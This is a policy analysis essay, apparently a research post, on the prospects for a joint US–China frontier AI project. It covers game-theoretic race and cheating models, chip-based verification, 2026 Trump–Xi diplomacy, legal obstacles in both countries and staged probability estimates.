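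In the linked version of niplav's race, the United States has a 63% chance of winning with a four-month lead and a 69% chance with a six-month lead, compared with the 75% calculated earlier for eight months. With a four- or six-month lead, it is the favourite but far from certain to win.

A bigger lead might not be safe to use anyway, since it would give China more reason to steal the technology or attack.

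A close race probably makes both governments more willing to sign an agreement, but also makes it easier for either to gain by breaking it. Roussel and colleagues found that the temptation to race ahead is strongest when the two sides are nearly level, and Gan finds that near equals have less time to respond to cheating.

### How much danger it takes to restrain two rivals

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) examines when two rival AI firms that maximise profit would restrain themselves without a government forcing them to. It only suggests, in a footnote, that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

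Each firm chooses how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, less than 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster may strike at any moment and end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own AI improves, and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's improves.

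The result depends on the "effective hazard", roughly the average danger of a race that starts from given levels of AI and safety. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5.

| Effective hazard | In the example | What is stable | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing | Either firm earns more by racing than by permanent restraint, whatever its rival does |
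| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or restraint | Both prefer restraint, but a firm that slows down alone loses ground |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Only restraint | Even against a rival that never slows, a leader gains by slowing for a while |

The middle row closely resembles a trust dilemma. Faster safety research and greater patience both make restraint easier to sustain.

But even a leader following a strategy of restraint keeps racing if AI is already far ahead of safety research, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and be too dangerous. Two rivals could therefore leave it too late to restrain themselves, even though they would have done so from a safer starting point.

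Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm hide its newest AI for a fixed time before deploying it. Restraint fails at low hazard no matter how short the delay is, and at high hazard it survives any delay. At intermediate hazard, it usually survives only if the delay is short, because with a long delay a firm can race in secret and build a lead that its rival can't undo.

By their formula, the longest delay that restraint can survive is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6, assuming that the hazard is constant once AI passes the safety limit and that future profits are discounted at a rate of 3. Secrecy does the most harm when the two sides only slightly prefer cooperation.

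Governments have more reason than these firms to show restraint, because a disaster would do them far more harm than lost profits. But they would also be more tempted to keep a model secret, since a government could use it immediately for spying or war, while a firm earns nothing from a hidden model until it is deployed.

### When cheating pays

AI chips might one day carry security processors that prove what the chips have been used for, or stop them from breaking agreed rules. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, the last of three reports on this technology, work out when a country would keep to an agreement that used it. A country complies if:

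U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

The 1 on the right is the value of continued cooperation. U(W) is the value of winning a race, P(doom) is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and P(W|D) is the chance that the country wins if it is the first to cheat. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both have a value of 0.

Suppose that winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. If cheating gives a country a 60% chance of winning, then:

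1.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.81

It does better by complying. If cheating gives it an 80% chance:

1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08

A side does better by cheating if doing so gives it more than a 74% chance of winning the race. If the cheating is detected quickly, the other side soon starts racing too, which keeps the cheater's chance near 50%. That chance rises the longer detection takes.

The line moves a lot with the value of winning. If winning is worth 2, a 56% chance is enough to make cheating pay. Fear of catastrophe works the other way. If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is above a third, even certain victory wouldn't justify cheating. (Aarne and Petrie print this limit as 1 ÷ U(W), but their inequality gives 1 − 1 ÷ U(W).)

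The formula probably makes compliance look too easy, because it counts defeat by another country as no better than extinction. Aarne and Petrie accept that most governments would disagree. If defeat is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the value of cheating in the 60% case rises from 0.81 to 0.99, almost exactly the threshold at which cheating becomes worthwhile.

The same inequality shows whether the leader would join at all, given its current chance of winning the race. If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, racing is worth 0.85 to a United States with a four-month lead, 0.93 with six months and 1.01 with eight. On these values it should join today, but only by a narrow margin, and a slightly longer lead would make racing the better choice.

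Aarne and Petrie think even a leader with an 80% chance of winning might join. By their formula, it would do so only if the chance of catastrophe were at least 17%, or if the other side made concessions that made the agreement worth more than 1 to the leader. China might find it hard to make those concessions in a joint project that is supposed to be equal.

The country that is ahead is more tempted to cheat later. In the linked race, two countries that start level reach the 74% line only when one gets nearly eight months ahead. If the United States kept its present six-month lead, it would need to gain less than two more months. A joint project that gave both countries the same models would remove that lead, making an American promise easier for China to believe, but it wouldn't remove the American advantage in chips.

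### What inspectors would check

Verification is possible because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Scher and colleagues designed their inspections for a halt, but a joint project would need much the same inspections to make sure that neither partner was training a rival model.

They would ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is strict, because by their figures the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much compute to train. A joint project would have to exempt itself from that limit.

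| What inspectors check | How they would check it | What might escape |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips | Sales records, compulsory reporting, spying, electricity use, surprise inspections | Chips that someone hid before the agreement |
| New chips | Tracking from the factory onwards | Smuggling, or a secret factory |
| Data centres | Monitoring whether chips are running old models or training new ones | Training spread over many small sites |
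| Training runs | Comparing the amount of computation with the limits | Better methods that need less computation |
| Research | Interviews and whistleblowers | Ideas that researchers keep to themselves |

Scher and colleagues believe their proposal would have been technically good enough to prevent superintelligence if governments had adopted it in 2025, but they warn that new ways of building AI could weaken it. The United States and China could also each use their own intelligence agencies to check compliance, so neither would have to rely on an inspector it didn't trust.

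Security processors could make the checks more precise, but each country would have to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting every chip with two, one designed by each side, and shutting the chip down if their outputs differ. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding a fault if 1,000 devices had been sabotaged, and a more than 99% chance if 5,000 had been.

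Secretly converting enough chips for a large training run would be risky, but a thief might need to compromise only one device to steal a finished model.

Inspections can also fail because they reveal too much. Katzke and Futerman describe research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this is why arms control is rare. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure the other side is complying, but not so much that they learn how to defeat it. The problem is worst when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is used throughout a country.

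Katzke and Futerman think AI in general fails both tests but superintelligence passes, because a project to build it would stand out and no economy depends on it before it exists. This is a reasonable argument for a ban, but a less convincing one for a joint project, which would build superintelligence and use it in both countries. Inspectors would then have to distinguish a secret project from much legitimate work with similar models, some of it military.

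### How much time there would be to respond

Detecting cheating is useful only if there is still time to respond. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calls this time the response window and asks how it changes during an agreed pause.

The scenario has a follower six months behind the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. (Scher and colleagues expected a pause to gain only about six months.) In the scenario, both countries then pause AI development but keep building data centres. If the follower starts cheating a year later, its extra computing power lets it catch up in 8.6 months. After two years it needs only 5.7 months, so the leader has about half as long to respond, even though the visible gap between them hasn't changed.

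Gan then gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperation, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 for an open race. A cheat that the other side catches in time ends up in the race, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught reaches 32%:

0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 = 2.5

Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, spending 1.5 achieves the 32% only if the window is at least 6.9 months long. The window falls below that length 18.9 months into the pause, and after that, achieving the 32% would cost each country more than it gains by cooperating.

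Other assumptions give very different dates:

| Assumption | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| A country needs two months to restart its own work | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
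| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never supportable |

These figures are illustrative, as Gan stresses, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The payoffs and the cost of monitoring are invented. Even the 31.8 months partly reflects the choice of a 36-month pause, because by then so little of the pause is left that the leader would restart before a cheat could catch up. The direction of the results is more believable than the dates. Cheaper monitoring and quicker responses make an agreement last longer, and growing computing power makes it shorter.

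A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but a government that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time.

Successful cheating might also gain the follower little. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first. Cheating benefits the follower only if it can do something important with its temporary lead.

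Detection deters cheating only if the other side believes the threatened response. Gan has the compliant country respond by restarting its own AI work, which makes sense only if what it regains outweighs the added danger. When Gan replaces the invented risks with the scenario's own, in which a full race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the compliant country would at first rather let the cheat go ahead, so its threat is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Restarting becomes worthwhile only after six months of safety research, and cooperation can be sustained from then until about month 10.

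Fear may not always make cooperation easier. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, and in Aarne and Petrie's, more danger always helps. In Gan's model, it helps only up to a point, after which a reckless government could exploit a frightened one.

Katzke and Futerman think the prospect of war might be enough to enforce an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find that sabotage might slow a secret project for a while. But if data centres became too well defended for sabotage or cyberattacks, missiles would be the only way left to attack them, and a mistaken accusation could start a nuclear war. They also mention economic sanctions, which are safer but might not deter a country that expected to win everything.

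### What a joint lab would let each side see

Each government would have its own people working in Goldstein and Salib's joint lab, so it would know what the lab could do, how it had done it and what it planned next. If both countries' staff had full access, neither side would need inspectors to check whether the lab was hiding a better model. Each side would also know what a frontier project currently requires, and so what to look for if the other were running a secret project elsewhere. If several of the other country's best researchers suddenly left the lab, that would be a warning that such a project might exist.

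None of this would reveal a secret project elsewhere to either government. Goldstein and Salib argue that if both countries were confident that the joint lab was the best in the world, they would need to know much less about other labs. But they could be confident of that only if they already had a good idea of what the other labs were doing. The joint lab would reduce the inspection needed to check the shared work, but the governments would still have to search for hidden chips and data centres.

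A joint lab that continues its research has one defence against cheating that a pause lacks, because it can outpace a secret project. In Gan's model, four times as much computing power makes research only twice as fast, so a secret project with a tenth of the joint lab's computing power would move at about 32% of the lab's speed. Even if it started from a stolen copy of the newest model, the secret project would fall further behind while the joint lab worked at full speed.

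If the joint lab stopped for six months to deal with a safety problem, the same secret project would gain the equivalent of about two months of the lab's normal progress. If the project had a quarter of the lab's computing power, it would gain three months. How long each partner was willing to stop would depend on how large a project it thought the other could hide.

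## Political and legal conditions in Washington and Beijing

A joint project would need both governments to agree to it and both countries' laws to allow it. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. So far they have agreed mainly on talks and an incident channel, the two lowest levels of cooperation described earlier.

### The diplomacy of 2026

Trump was in Beijing from 13 to 15 May, on the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. He and Xi agreed that their countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). They also discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

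*Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, found few major new deals and predicted that future meetings would manage tensions rather than resolve them. But a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) thought the meeting had helped give talks on AI a more practical framework, and that the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising.

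Events over the next four months partly supported the Fudan view. News of a planned AI dialogue came out on 21 July, according to Asia Times (2026), and the two sides held the first session in September, during trade talks in the United States. China's Commerce Ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), placed the session under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. The two governments had already held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under the Biden administration. Attaching the dialogue to trade talks gives it a regular schedule, but a breakdown over tariffs could halt the AI talks too.

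Xi then paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the official Chinese list of results. In the seventh item, on AI, the two countries agreed to a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to a channel for AI incidents. The item doesn't mention joint research, inspections or limits on development. Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

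CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

Trump's position was unclear. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) collects his statements from that month. He called fears about AI a hoax and told the United Nations that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control the technology. A few hours before meeting Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". But according to the Chinese government's account of the meeting, Trump said that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. This was the strongest endorsement of cooperation attributed to him that month, and the White House had not published its own account by the next morning.

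The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November and lasted about an hour. BigGo Finance reported that the two leaders had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, but neither government appears to have published them. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account doesn't describe any specific safety mechanism. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the leaders did agree to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

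The most concrete result came out a day later, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both presidents wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of this promise: that humans take part in any military decision an AI makes, and that no major military operation begins without a human. Under the second version, a general might be able to order an attack and then let thousands of drones pick their own targets, which the first version would rule out.

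Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Even the weaker version of the new promise goes further, but Bessent's description seems to be the only source for it.

### The November round and the Miami meeting

As of 5 December, neither government appears to have announced that the November round of the AI dialogue took place, or what came of it. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the talks were still pending on 17 November, and the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

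The silence is only weak evidence that the round didn't happen. The public learned of the September session from a Commerce Ministry press conference several days later, so officials may have met again without saying much. They might also count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the round. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the White House as promising an exchange "by November", while the Chinese text said "in November". Still, a round that produced a definition of an AI incident would have been worth announcing.

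Trump and Xi are due to meet a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They will probably have to settle tariff cuts there and the future of a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027. That would leave them less time to discuss AI.

### Keeping the American lead

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover data centres in other countries where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Companies could get around the earlier controls by renting, since they don't need to own a chip to train a model on it. Bessent said the best chip China can buy under licence is still Nvidia's H200, which is one tier below the company's best.

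Bessent has probably done more than any other American official to set up the AI dialogue, but he doesn't present it as a step towards sharing technology. He told CNBC that American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In his speech before the summit, he warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries, The Straits Times reported. A joint project would reverse current American policy because it would deliberately give up the American lead.

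Washington has also acted against the kind of company a joint lab would need. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) reports that the US government told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their computer systems. Goldstein and Salib had suggested merging DeepSeek with OpenAI. The order doesn't cover private business, and Microsoft had already offered one of DeepSeek's models to its customers. But it would be strange for the government to co-own a lab formed partly from a company whose products it bars from its own computers.

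Espionage makes all this more sensitive. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that, around the time of the May summit, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged in a memo that Chinese groups were trying to steal American companies' best AI on a huge scale. A joint lab would put large numbers of American and Chinese researchers in the same building, so such suspicions would come up constantly, whether or not they were justified.

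Trump's objection to global rules that could stifle AI, which he repeated in Shenzhen, may matter less than it seems, because a project with two members isn't a global rule. He may find a bilateral deal that he negotiated himself easier to accept than an international regulator. On this point MAGIC, with its worldwide ban, looks further from American policy than a two-country lab does.

### What Beijing wants

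Xi has been more consistent. In July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he called for shared governance rules and technical standards. At the White House in September, he said that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, and that AI must stay under human control. In Shenzhen, he repeated the point about human control.

These statements are compatible with a joint project, but they don't propose one. "Not guarding against each other" could equally be a request to lift the chip controls. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) suggests that Beijing wants the dialogue to help AI progress as well as reduce its dangers. The country that is behind also gives up little by appealing for cooperation. China would show more commitment by offering a substantial concession, such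 as inspections of its data centres.

Beijing has other ways to gain influence over AI besides a deal with Washington. Asia Times reported that it made AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, at the July conference. It has also proposed its own international body, WAICO, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download. Leading its own organization would appeal to Beijing more than a minority share in an American-led project.

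Self-reliance in chips is another such alternative. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s. Bessent thinks this is because they are building up a domestic supply, though he believes they are many years behind. Stan had reported in September that chips the US had licensed for sale were still not reaching China. Asia Times describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that more restrictions will only speed up self-reliance.

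If that's right, access to American chips is a less valuable bargaining offer than it would have been a few years ago, and will lose more value as Chinese chips improve. Verification would also become harder, because inspectors could follow imported chips through sales records in several countries but would depend on Chinese cooperation to count chips from Chinese factories.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

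Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China doesn't appear to be racing towards AGI. They saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They found that most of China's influential policy advisers weren't convinced AGI was imminent, and that its top leaders hadn't made AGI a national target. When Chinese companies produced models close to the best Western ones in 2024, the government responded by pushing businesses to adopt AI.

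They also point to evidence that China takes the risks seriously. In a 2024 resolution, the Communist Party's leadership proposed a system for overseeing AI security. In February 2025, Chinese experts, with government support, launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Some barriers to cooperation were American or Western decisions, such as leaving Chinese institutions out of the international network of AI safety institutes and putting the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a US trade blacklist.

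This is good evidence about what China's government was saying and funding in 2025, but it is weaker for the end of 2026, because AI has advanced a great deal since 2025 and advisers who doubted AGI may have changed their minds. Companies can also race without a national plan, as Alibaba's announcement about superintelligence suggests. Outsiders might not see a secret military programme, although a very large one would be hard to hide.

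People who favour cooperation usually treat this argument as good news. It is good news for a pause, because a government that isn't racing would give up little by promising not to. It is less clearly good for a joint project, because Beijing has little reason to pay for half of an AGI lab and accept foreign inspectors for a technology it doesn't expect soon. If Beijing took AGI more seriously, its interest in joint development would probably grow, but so would its interest in racing.

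### What would have to change in law

Suppose that both leaders decided to go ahead. The table shows who could remove each of the main obstacles.

| What would have to change | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips and know-how | The president, through the Commerce Department | The national leadership |
| Limits on sharing personal data | The president, for most kinds of data | The national leadership |
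| Limits on investing in the other country's AI | The president can allow exceptions; repeal needs Congress | The national leadership |
| Security clearances for the other side's staff | The president, for most secrets | The national leadership |
| Public money | Congress | The national leadership, with formal approval by the legislature |
| A binding treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting | The national leadership, with formal approval by the legislature |
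| Participation by companies | Directors, and usually shareholders if there is a merger | Owners, under strong official pressure |

Export controls are among the easiest barriers for a president to change, though they look like the biggest. The Commerce Department writes the rules under a 2018 law that gives the executive wide discretion, and can change them without the public consultation that most regulations require. Some members of Congress have proposed limiting this discretion by giving Congress the power to block sales of advanced chips.

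The same rules cover know-how. If an engineer in California explains controlled technology to a Chinese colleague, the conversation legally counts as an export to China, unless the colleague is a permanent resident of the United States. Much AI research falls outside these controls, which is one reason American labs can employ so many Chinese citizens. The design of advanced chips is more tightly controlled, so a joint lab that only trained models would need fewer licences than one that also designed its own chips.

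Models might also count as weapons. A law that Congress passed after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 bars exports of military equipment to China, but the president can lift the ban by reporting to Congress that doing so is in the national interest.

Separate rules cover data and investment. Since April 2025, the Justice Department has restricted Chinese access to large collections of Americans' sensitive personal data, such as health and location records. The restrictions can apply to an employee who can read the data. The department can license exceptions.

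Treasury rules forbid Americans from investing in Chinese companies that train AI systems using more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and joint ventures count as investments. A frontier project would easily exceed that limit. The Treasury can exempt a deal it considers in the national interest. But in December 2025 Congress wrote restrictions on such investments into law, so a president alone can no longer abolish them.

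Security clearances depend mostly on a 1995 executive order, which generally reserves classified information for US citizens. It makes a narrow exception for foreigners with rare expertise, who may see only what the government is willing to release to their own country. For Chinese citizens that would be very little, but a president could decide that the whole project was releasable to China, or rewrite the order.

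Funding a joint project would be harder, because under the Constitution the government can spend only what Congress has approved. The American half of the Clean Energy Research Center cost about $75 million over five years, which is small enough to find in existing budgets. A frontier AI project would need many billions. Presidents sometimes find new uses for money they already have. In August 2025, the Trump administration converted grants for chip factories into a stake of about 10% in Intel. But Congress could forbid such a move for a joint project by adding a sentence to a spending bill, as it did with NASA.

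A US president can sometimes join an international project through an executive agreement instead of a treaty, which avoids the need for a Senate vote. The United States joined the International Space Station this way. But a later president can usually leave such an agreement without the Senate's approval too.

The companies are another obstacle. Most large American companies are registered in Delaware, where a merger normally needs approval from the board and from holders of a majority of the voting shares. Investors who expect enormous profits from AGI would want a high price for sharing it with a rival state. The president can't simply take over the companies. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman had no authority to seize steel mills without authorization from Congress, even during the Korean War.

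A research contract would avoid much of this, because a board can usually approve one without asking shareholders. A project that hires companies, as MacAskill proposes, is therefore easier to set up than the merger Goldstein and Salib propose.

### The obstacles on the Chinese side

China has similar rules, but fewer people can block a change to them. Its Commerce Ministry helps maintain a list of technologies that companies can't export without permission. In 2020 the government added recommendation algorithms to the list, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. Other laws restrict sending important data abroad and require people with access to state secrets to get permission before they travel. The leadership can change or waive all of these rules, and the full National People's Congress has never voted down a bill.

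The Chinese state can put great pressure on private companies. In November 2020, regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's public share sale two days before trading was due to start.

Beijing's freedom to act makes it easier for China to join a project, but it also makes China's promises harder for a partner to trust. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations and citizens to assist the state's intelligence work. Beijing could exempt the lab's staff, but American officials would have to believe that the exemption was real, and they could not rely on a Chinese court to enforce it against the leadership. American promises are credible once Congress has passed them into law, but that may take too long given how fast the technology is developing.

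### Whether a crisis would change the politics

A serious AI accident could make a joint project acceptable much sooner than ordinary diplomacy would. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the usual precedent. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline the following June and a partial ban on nuclear tests in August, after years of inconclusive talks about testing. Congress can also move quickly when frightened. In March 2020 it passed a relief package of about $2 trillion just over two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic.

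Many of the American obstacles are rules that a president can change alone. Trump's position changed considerably in 2026, from a May meeting that produced nothing on AI to a reported agreement on guardrails in November, and no public disaster forced the change.

But the pandemic that moved Congress so quickly also worsened relations between the United States and China, because each government blamed the other. An AI crisis could improve relations or worsen them, depending largely on who seemed responsible. If a model escaped its developer's control and damaged both countries, their leaders would have a common problem. If hackers used a Chinese model to shut down American hospitals, the United States would probably tighten controls. Bessent is already describing Chinese models as a threat of that kind.

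Even the Cuban missile crisis led to a hotline and a limit on nuclear testing, not a joint laboratory. In an AI emergency, two frightened governments would probably first try something simple, such as halting the most dangerous training. They might be too busy or too suspicious to negotiate ownership, voting rights and custody of the model weights. A crisis is more likely to lead to a joint project if somebody has already worked out these details.

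A crisis over another issue could end the talks. In Shenzhen, Xi warned that the United States must handle Taiwan correctly to avoid a serious upheaval in relations, according to the Russian version of Xinhua's official account, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026). Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a conflict there would affect a joint project's hardware supply as well as its politics.

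### A détente that rests on two leaders

In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders hugged and held hands, and that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he hadn't done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Close relations between leaders can get a stalled negotiation moving, but they are a poor foundation for an institution that has to last for years.

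Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the Constitution doesn't allow him another. Xi has no term limit, but he is 73, and the Communist Party is due to choose its leadership again in 2027. Trump's power at home has already shrunk, since Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections. A joint project would need them to fund a deal Trump had made with a rival many of them distrust. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see Washington's changing politics as one of the main tests of the détente, along with the chip restrictions and the unfinished tariff deal.

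Two recent precedents suggest that a joint project might not survive a change of president. The Biden administration's AI dialogue with China met once, in Geneva, and did not continue under Trump. In 2015 Barack Obama agreed to a deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme without submitting it to the Senate as a treaty, and Trump withdrew in 2018. If a president created a joint AI project by waiving export controls and rewriting executive orders, the next president could reverse those decisions in the first week.

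That would do more harm than ending a dialogue, because each side might leave with a copy of the shared model and a reason to race.

A project might not need to last much beyond Trump's and Xi's time in office. Kokotajlo's median estimate has AI fully automating AI research by the end of 2028, a few weeks before Trump leaves office. If that is roughly right, the most dangerous period would begin while both leaders who made the deal were still in power. If AGI takes until the mid-2030s, the project would have to survive at least two American presidential elections and would need Congress's support from the beginning.

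## Estimating the probability of success

A joint AI project could fail at four points. The two governments might never open negotiations. They might negotiate without signing anything, or sign without getting the project running. Or they might start it and then betray it or let it fall behind. It's easier to estimate the chance of failure at each point than to guess the overall chance of success.

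Each step needs a definition strict enough that two people would agree on whether it had happened:

- Negotiation: officials bargain over a specific plan to fund, oversee and use frontier AI together. The present dialogue on risks and benefits doesn't count.
- Signature: both governments sign an agreement by the end of 2030 that settles control, access and limits on outside training.
- Launch: within about a year, both governments pay their share and the project begins training a frontier model.
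- Holding: for the next four years, the project stays at the frontier and neither country secretly builds something better.

Multiplying the first three probabilities gives the chance of formation. Multiplying that by the chance of holding gives the overall chance of success.

| Step | Pessimistic case | Optimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | 10% | 40% |
| Signature, if they negotiate | 30% | 50% |
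| Launch, if they sign | 60% | 80% |
| Formation | 1.8% | 16% |
| Holding, if it launches | 50% | 70% |
| Overall success | 0.9% | 11% |

These percentages are illustrative guesses made for this calculation, and nobody else appears to have published estimates of the four steps. The optimistic result is about 12 times the pessimistic one. The estimates for negotiation differ by a factor of four, far more than those for any other step, so the main disagreement is about whether talks on a joint project will ever begin.

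### What would change each number

There is little sign of such talks now. If a senior official on either side publicly proposed shared development, an estimate of 10% would be too low. The probability also depends on what leaders expect from AI. In his plan for an international project, published by Forethought, MacAskill says such a project is more likely if American leaders come to believe in an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. But he thinks they are more likely to see AI as a technology on the scale of electricity or the internet.

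The best evidence that the two countries will sign an agreement would be consensus on its hardest clauses, such as a trial inspection of a data centre in each country. A long deadlock over how to divide computing power would justify a lower estimate. The length of the talks matters too. The first American–Soviet talks on limiting nuclear arms took 30 months, from November 1969 to May 1972. The New START treaty of 2010 took about a year, but by then the two sides had decades of practice. If talks on a joint project began in January 2028 and took 30 months, they would finish in mid-2030, under a different American president.

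Launch has the most encouraging historical record, since the Space Station, ITER and the clean energy centre all went ahead once the rivals had signed. That record alone would support a probability of 80% or more, but the estimate should be lower because a frontier AI project would cost far more than the clean energy centre and have less time to find the money than ITER had. The estimate would rise if Congress voted money for the project before the signing, and fall if the president planned to pay for it by redirecting existing funds.

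If the project has a 50% chance of holding for four years, its risk of failure is about 16% a year. A 70% chance means about 8.5% a year. The two governments could test these estimates before relying on them. Each could try to hide a few thousand chips from the other's inspectors, and if the inspectors kept finding them, 70% might be too low. Discovering one large unreported data centre would make even 50% hard to defend.

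### Why each step has to assume the earlier ones

Chains of probabilities like this one can underestimate the chance of success, a well-known fault. *Multiple stage fallacy* examines the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. Six 50% chances multiply to 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. A 50% chance at each of the remaining two would have given him a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

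A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than most people first thought. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes the rule that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky drew from such cases, which is to estimate the probability of a later stage assuming that every earlier stage has happened.

An invented example shows how much this could matter here. Say there is a 10% chance that both governments become seriously frightened of AI. Frightened governments have an 80% chance of negotiating over a joint project and, if they do, a 50% chance of signing. For governments that aren't frightened, the figures are 3% and 10%. The overall chance of negotiation is then:

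0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 10.7%

If the governments are negotiating at all, there is a 75% chance that they are frightened (0.08 ÷ 0.107), so the chance that they sign is 40%. Multiplying this by the 10.7% chance that they negotiate gives a 4.3% chance of an agreement. An estimate of signing based on today's politics would average over frightened and unfrightened governments, giving 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 14%, and so only a 1.5% chance of an agreement. That is about a third of the correct figure, because it counts the same hostility twice, first as a reason not to talk and again as a reason not to sign.

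Published forecasts can lead to the same mistake. For *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney ran a workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. Participants were told to assume that the United States would be the first country to build an AI able to speed up AI research tenfold, and would do so by 2035. They then estimated the probability that a project led by the US government would build it. The average estimate was 34%, with a 90% confidence interval from 11% to 61%.

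That 34% doesn't fit the launch step, because a government that has just signed an agreement to fund a frontier project is no longer a typical government. It also covers a very different kind of project. According to *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a leading reason participants gave for expecting a government project was the military threat from China, so many of the projects they had in mind were presumably meant to beat China.

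Conditioning on negotiations starting, or on a project forming, doesn't always raise the estimate. The Americans and Soviets kept talking in 1946 after both had largely given up on agreement, so the start of negotiations can be weaker evidence than it seems. A very close race might bring the governments together, but it would also make cheating more effective, so a project that forms for that reason may be less likely to last.

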